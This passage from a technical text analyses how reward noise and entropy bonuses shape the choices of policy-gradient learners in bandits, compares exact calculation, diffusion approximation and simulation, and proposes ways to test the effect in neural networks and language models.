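$$2\eta p(1-p)\left[(\mu_R-\mu_S)-\tau z\right].$$

The entropy bonus pulls the policy toward equal probabilities and can prevent lock-in. If the safe action's average reward is 0.01 higher and $\tau=0.01$, the average step is zero at a gap of −1, where the learner still chooses the risky action 27 per cent of the time. That share could be mistaken for a preference for risk. The bonus also favours whichever kind of action is more numerous. With three risky actions and one safe one, equal probabilities would give the risky ones a combined 75 per cent. Experimenters can control for these effects by setting the bonus to zero, or by giving the shared-noise condition the same bonus and the same number of actions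 of each kind.

### Exact calculation, approximation and simulation

An exact calculation follows every possible sequence of rewards. When only one action is noisy and it pays ±1, there are at most $2^{n+1}-1$ possible policies after $n$ rounds, which is 7 after two rounds, about 2 million after 20 and about 2 billion after 30. We can therefore use an exact calculation to prove what happens in a short run, even at large learning rates, but not in a long one. It is also the best way to check a simulation. At $\eta=1$, for example, it gives the risky action an average probability of 0.5029 after two rounds. A simulation would need about 21,000 runs to distinguish that from 0.5 by two standard errors.

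The diffusion approximation covers the long run and shows how the results change with the learning rate, the noise and the number of rounds. Its weakness is that the continuous process differs from the real learner. Jia and Ouyang bound the error for smooth quantities, such as the average probability, over a fixed stretch of rescaled time. The share of runs in which the noisy action is ahead is not smooth, because it jumps when a run's probability of choosing that action crosses one half. Their limit still applies to this share at a fixed time, but their error bound does not. Neither result covers how accurate the approximation remains as time grows indefinitely.

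Simulation works for any update rule, including rules too complicated for exact calculation or the diffusion approximation. It establishes results only for the settings and run lengths tried, within sampling error, and cannot show that a learner will never switch. The three methods are most convincing when used together. Exact calculation covers the first few rounds, simulation shows how the real algorithm behaves over longer runs, and the diffusion approximation explains the pattern.

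### From a table of logits to a neural network

A neural network computes all its logits from the same parameters, so an update after one choice can also change its choices in other situations.

When prompts share weights, a noisy reward on one prompt can change the model's preference on another. Suppose a model faces two prompts, each with a safe and a risky answer, and computes the logit gap between the answers as a weighted sum of the prompt's two features, using the same weights for both prompts. The features are (1, 0) for the first prompt and (0.6, 0.8) for the second. A noisy reward on the first prompt that moves its gap by 0.2 also moves the second prompt's gap by 0.12, even if the second prompt's rewards have no noise and its policy is already concentrated.

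Shared parameters could therefore weaken the preference found in a bandit. Noise from other prompts keeps moving the gap whichever answer dominates, which pushes the long-run share from two thirds back toward one half, as noise in both actions does. But shared parameters could also spread a preference across prompts. If the noisy answers to many prompts are all long, a few lucky scores can raise the probability of long answers on all prompts.

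Lin and colleagues tested learners on six-action bandits, with all six logits computed from three shared parameters. In each of five problems, they kept the mean rewards fixed and tried three noise distributions. With every distribution and learning rate tried, most runs approached the best action within a million updates. This is evidence that sharing parameters need not prevent learning from noisy rewards, but the features met the conditions of their convergence theorems and each setting had only five runs. The experiment also could not reveal a preference between equally good actions, because no two actions had equal means.

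A language model's answer is also a sequence of choices, one for each token. A single noisy score changes the probabilities of all these choices, some of which may be near 1 and others near 0. The sign of the drift can differ between tokens, so the two-action formula does not give the drift for the whole answer. Adaptive optimisers and reward normalisation change the update steps further.

An experimenter could still use the bandit design by training a model to begin each answer with one of two arbitrary markers, giving both the same mean reward, and adding noise to the reward of one marker, chosen at random for each training run. Each run would count as one observation, because all the prompts in a run share parameters. If the outcomes of 1,000 prompts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as two independent outcomes.

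Hundreds of full training runs would take a lot of compute for a large model. An experimenter can use less by copying one partly trained model many times and training each copy briefly with new reward draws. This measures the average shift from that particular policy, which the experimenter can compare with the shift under shared noise. It does not show where a full training run would end.
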